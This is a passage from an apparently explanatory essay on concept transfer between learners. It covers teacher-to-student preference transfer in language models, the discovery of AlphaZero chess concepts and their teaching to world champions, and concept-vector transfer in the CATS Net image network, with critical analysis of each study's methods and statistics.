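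The answers that became more likely were often related to the teacher's preference. A teacher that liked emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". With a teacher that liked vermilion, the student's scores for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had all risen by similar amounts after 50 training steps. By the end of training, the average log-probability of "red" was 10.89 higher than in the control student (about 54,000 times as likely), that of "scarlet" was 6.21 higher, and that of "vermilion" was only 0.16 higher (1.2 times as likely).

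These gains are relative, so a very rare answer can become many times more likely and still be rare. But Zhao and Zhong also compared final probabilities, and they report that other answers still often ended up more likely than the one the teacher preferred.

Related preferences also increased together when the teacher produced code or solutions to mathematics problems. For number sequences, the grouping was broadly similar across five models. This grouping is hard to reconcile with Hadley and Gultepe's prediction, based on the accidental account, that there is no guarantee a tiger lover and a lion lover will produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong found that the more similarly two preferences changed a teacher's number probabilities, the more they tended to transfer to each other, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.63 when students trained on sampled numbers.

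The two accounts may be compatible. If the instructions to love tigers and to love lions shift the activations in similar directions, even an accidental connection would turn those shifts into similar changes in the numbers. This also fits Zhao and Zhong's finding that the best predictor of what students would acquire was the effect of adding the teacher's shift directly to the untrained model. For colours, this predictor had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual transfer. A direction for "emerald" that also raises "green" is similar to the "dog" direction that Murphy and Brostow transferred between language models, which also raised "puppy".

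Tang and colleagues found narrower transfer when they tested ten animals in four Pythia models. The probability of the teacher's preferred animal rose by an average of 29 to 47 percentage points, depending on the animal, while the other nine together lost 1 or 2 points. Even a preference for cats or lions didn't noticeably spread to the other cats on the list. These teachers had learned their preference from sentences that ended with the animal's name, which may have tied the preference more closely to a particular word than a general instruction would. Tang and colleagues also measured changes in probability instead of ratios, so they would have missed a large relative gain by a rare answer.

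The usual scoring method counts only the target word, so it can record a related preference as a failure to transfer anything. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of a wolf-loving teacher often chose the wolverine, and that students of a dragonfly-loving teacher often liked bees.

Students can also change in ways other than which animal or person they choose. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment, the untrained Qwen model and the control students refused to name a favourite politician about 20% to 25% of the time. Students of teachers with a favourite politician refused less often. In the animal tests, only about half of the Qwen students' replies were valid one-word answers, down from about 99%.

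## Giving a new concept to a learner that lacks it

Transferring a direction or a liking for owls relies on a concept that the receiver already has. The digit classifier that learned from random noise did gain something new, but it learned all ten digits together. Two research projects tried to give a learner one specific concept that it lacked. One used example positions to teach world champions chess ideas from a computer program. The other passed a list of 20 numbers from one neural network to another.

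### Looking for chess ideas that people don't have

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They couldn't build a probe in the usual way, because that requires labeled examples and people can't label a concept they don't know.

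They used AlphaZero's own choices instead. To pick a move, AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses this to explore many possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it increases something, such as the activity of its pieces, then some direction in the activations should score higher along the preferred line than along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues looked for the simplest such direction:

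minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small sets most entries to zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it.

Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the rejected line. The differences are (2, 0) and (2, −1). If the preferred line must score at least 1 higher at both steps, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second number no weight.

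AlphaZero may also prefer a line because it avoids something, so the researchers reversed the inequality for those cases. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off a few moves later. Each added line gives v more conditions to meet, which makes v less likely to mix several concepts.

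The researchers looked for unfamiliar ideas where they seemed likely, in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so AlphaZero learned whatever separates them late in training. The researchers also chose two late layers in which AlphaZero's games produce more varied activations than grandmasters' games do. In one of these layers, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

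Another chess program shows a similar pattern. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers.

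### Filtering the candidates

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples. For each vector v, the researchers collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scores higher along v than a rejected line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions, then tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

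Students learned the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they did as well on the test positions as AlphaZero would after 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

Any training from a stronger player might help a student, so the researchers trained a control group on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This control is especially important here because the student is an earlier version of its teacher. The theorem about subliminal learning implies that imitating the final version on almost any position should move an earlier version toward it. Students trained on a concept's examples improved more on that concept than the control students did, but they also improved more on random positions. If the examples had taught only the concept, the two groups should have done about equally well on those positions.

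The novelty filter asked whether AlphaZero's games or human games provide better building blocks for v. The researchers took the k main directions from each set of games, rebuilt v as closely as possible from each, and subtracted one error from the other:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The squared errors are then 0.64 and 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

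A positive score is limited evidence that people don't know an idea, because it only reflects how they play. Grandmasters may understand the idea well but rarely use it, perhaps because they consider it too risky or because their openings seldom lead to suitable positions.

### Teaching four world champions

The human test involved four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase:

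1. The player chose a move in each position, without any help.
2. The player saw the same positions again, this time with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred.
3. The player chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

The researchers never named or described a concept. They assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

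| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently because it divides both scores by 16.

All four players improved, but the evidence for individual concepts is weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The players also studied different concepts, so no concept was tested on more than one person.

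The bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The control students had practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster did the same. The players may just have learned to expect strange moves and look for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that champions are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. Testing each player on some puzzles from concepts they hadn't studied would have helped to settle the question. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

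Two puzzles for the same concept show how hard it is to know what a player learned. In one, the grandmaster moves a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacks a knight with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which later lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. In the other, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

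Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. The player who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 new ones afterward. The player may have learned something broader, such as "consider quiet moves before a sacrifice", or something narrower that happened to fit two of the new puzzles.

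### A network with an input for concepts

AlphaZero's vector v never reached the grandmasters. It only selected the positions they studied, and each player had to work out an idea from those. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, built a network that can take in a concept as a vector. They call it CATS Net, and it has two modules:

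- The task-solving module receives 2,048 numbers that describe an image and answers yes or no.
- The concept-abstraction module receives a concept vector of 20 numbers and determines which question the other module answers. With the "apple" vector, the question is whether the image shows an apple.

The concept-abstraction module does this by gating. It turns the concept vector into a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the image features by them, entry by entry:

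z = x ⊙ g

Suppose an image's features x are "round", "shiny" and "furry", with the values (4, 3, 5). If the "apple" vector produces the gates (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), the next layer receives (3.6, 2.4, 0.5), so furriness has little effect. If the "rabbit" vector produces the gates (0.3, 0.1, 0.9), the next layer receives (1.2, 0.3, 4.5) instead. CATS Net applies gates this way at three successive layers.

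The concept vectors start as random numbers. Training then alternates between adjusting the weights of both modules while the vectors stay fixed and adjusting the vectors while the weights stay fixed. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the trained networks answered correctly for 86% to 100% of new images, depending on the category.

### Passing "apple" to another network

The transfer experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. Guo and colleagues trained a teacher network on all 100 and a student network on 99. They did this 100 times, leaving out a different category each time.

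The two networks start from different random numbers, so their concept vectors don't match. The researchers compared the distances between concepts in the teacher with those in the student, much as Laakso and Cottrell did with colours, and found an average correlation of only 0.35. They therefore trained a third network, the translation module, to turn the teacher's vectors into the student's. They trained it on 9,603 examples, using 97 slightly different teacher vectors for each of the 99 shared categories. They then put the teacher's vector for the missing category through the translation module and gave the result to the student.

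With that vector and no change to its weights, the student could detect whether an image belonged to a category it had never been trained to recognize. Its average accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This accuracy doesn't show that the student received the exact concept. CIFAR-100 groups apples with oranges, pears, mushrooms and sweet peppers. Suppose half the test images show apples and the rest come evenly from the other 99 categories. A student that labeled everything in the group as an apple would be right about every apple and wrong about only four in 99 of the other images, for an accuracy of 98%. A vector for "fruit or vegetable" could therefore score much higher than 72.9%. Giving the student its own vector for "pear" and testing it on apples would be a useful comparison.

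Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the teacher contributed little that was specific to it. Guo and colleagues trained networks using ordinary word vectors, which come from the way words are used in text, as the concept vectors for 99 categories, then supplied the word vector for the missing category. These networks were right 74.7% of the time, without a teacher that had processed images of that category. Vectors based on people's judgements of which objects are similar gave 69.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because these networks used the same kind of vector from the start and needed no translation. But the rough position of "apple" among 99 familiar concepts seems to be enough to produce most of the effect.

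### What the student already had

The teacher and student had the same design and 99 concepts in common. They also had a translation module trained on those concepts. Judging by the published layer sizes, this module has about 2.3 million weights, nearly five times as many as the student's two modules combined.

More importantly, both networks got their 2,048 image features from the same copy of ResNet50, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, whose categories include African and Indian elephants. When "elephant" was the missing category, the student had never learned to answer yes to elephants, but its features came from a network that had learned to tell the two kinds apart.

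Some of the images may also have been in the image encoder's training data. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that 229 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100 also appear in ImageNet's training set. That is too few to explain the result. The overlap in categories matters much more, and a better test would use an encoder that had never been trained on anything like the missing category.

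The student's fixed weights also limit what the transfer can do. Each possible list of 20 numbers makes the student behave as a particular classifier, and the teacher's vector can only select from these. If none of them recognizes apples, no vector will make the student do so. The transfer resembles steering in this respect. The student gained the ability to detect something new on request, but the vector didn't create the means of detecting it.

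### Examples and vectors

Teaching by example is the more general method. A grandmaster's brain can't take in AlphaZero's activations directly, and no one knows how to translate them into a form it could use, but AlphaZero and a grandmaster can both work with a chess position. The learner has to work out the concept from the examples, which takes a lot of prior knowledge. The champions already understood sacrifices, weakened kings and quiet moves, but the way AlphaZero combined them seemed new. Schut and colleagues chose players this strong because they expected the concepts to be just within such players' reach. A beginner would probably learn very little from the same puzzles.

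Several ideas can fit the same set of examples. Schut and colleagues used v to choose the positions, but the learner's version of the concept may not match v on other positions. A vector avoids this problem in principle, because the receiver doesn't have to infer the new concept from examples. But the translation module can introduce its own errors, and it has to learn from concepts that both networks have already formed from thousands of images.

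Using a teacher's vector may not save a student many examples, either. When Guo and colleagues produced extra vectors for a category, they kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted only each vector's 20 numbers, using two images of that category and one from each of the other 99. If vectors found this way work well, a student with two pictures of apples could find its own "apple" vector without a teacher.

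One clear advantage of CATS Net is that a new concept can't disturb the old ones. The student's weights stay the same, so its answers for the other 99 categories don't change. This separation comes from the design, much as gradient masking gives a subject its own part of a network during training. It doesn't show that concepts in ordinary networks are separate. The transferred concept of "apple" may still be too broad and cover other fruit.

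Training altered the chess students' weights, which is closer to installing a concept, but they also improved on random positions, which shows that they learned more than the concept itself. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters also got better at puzzles outside the concepts they studied.
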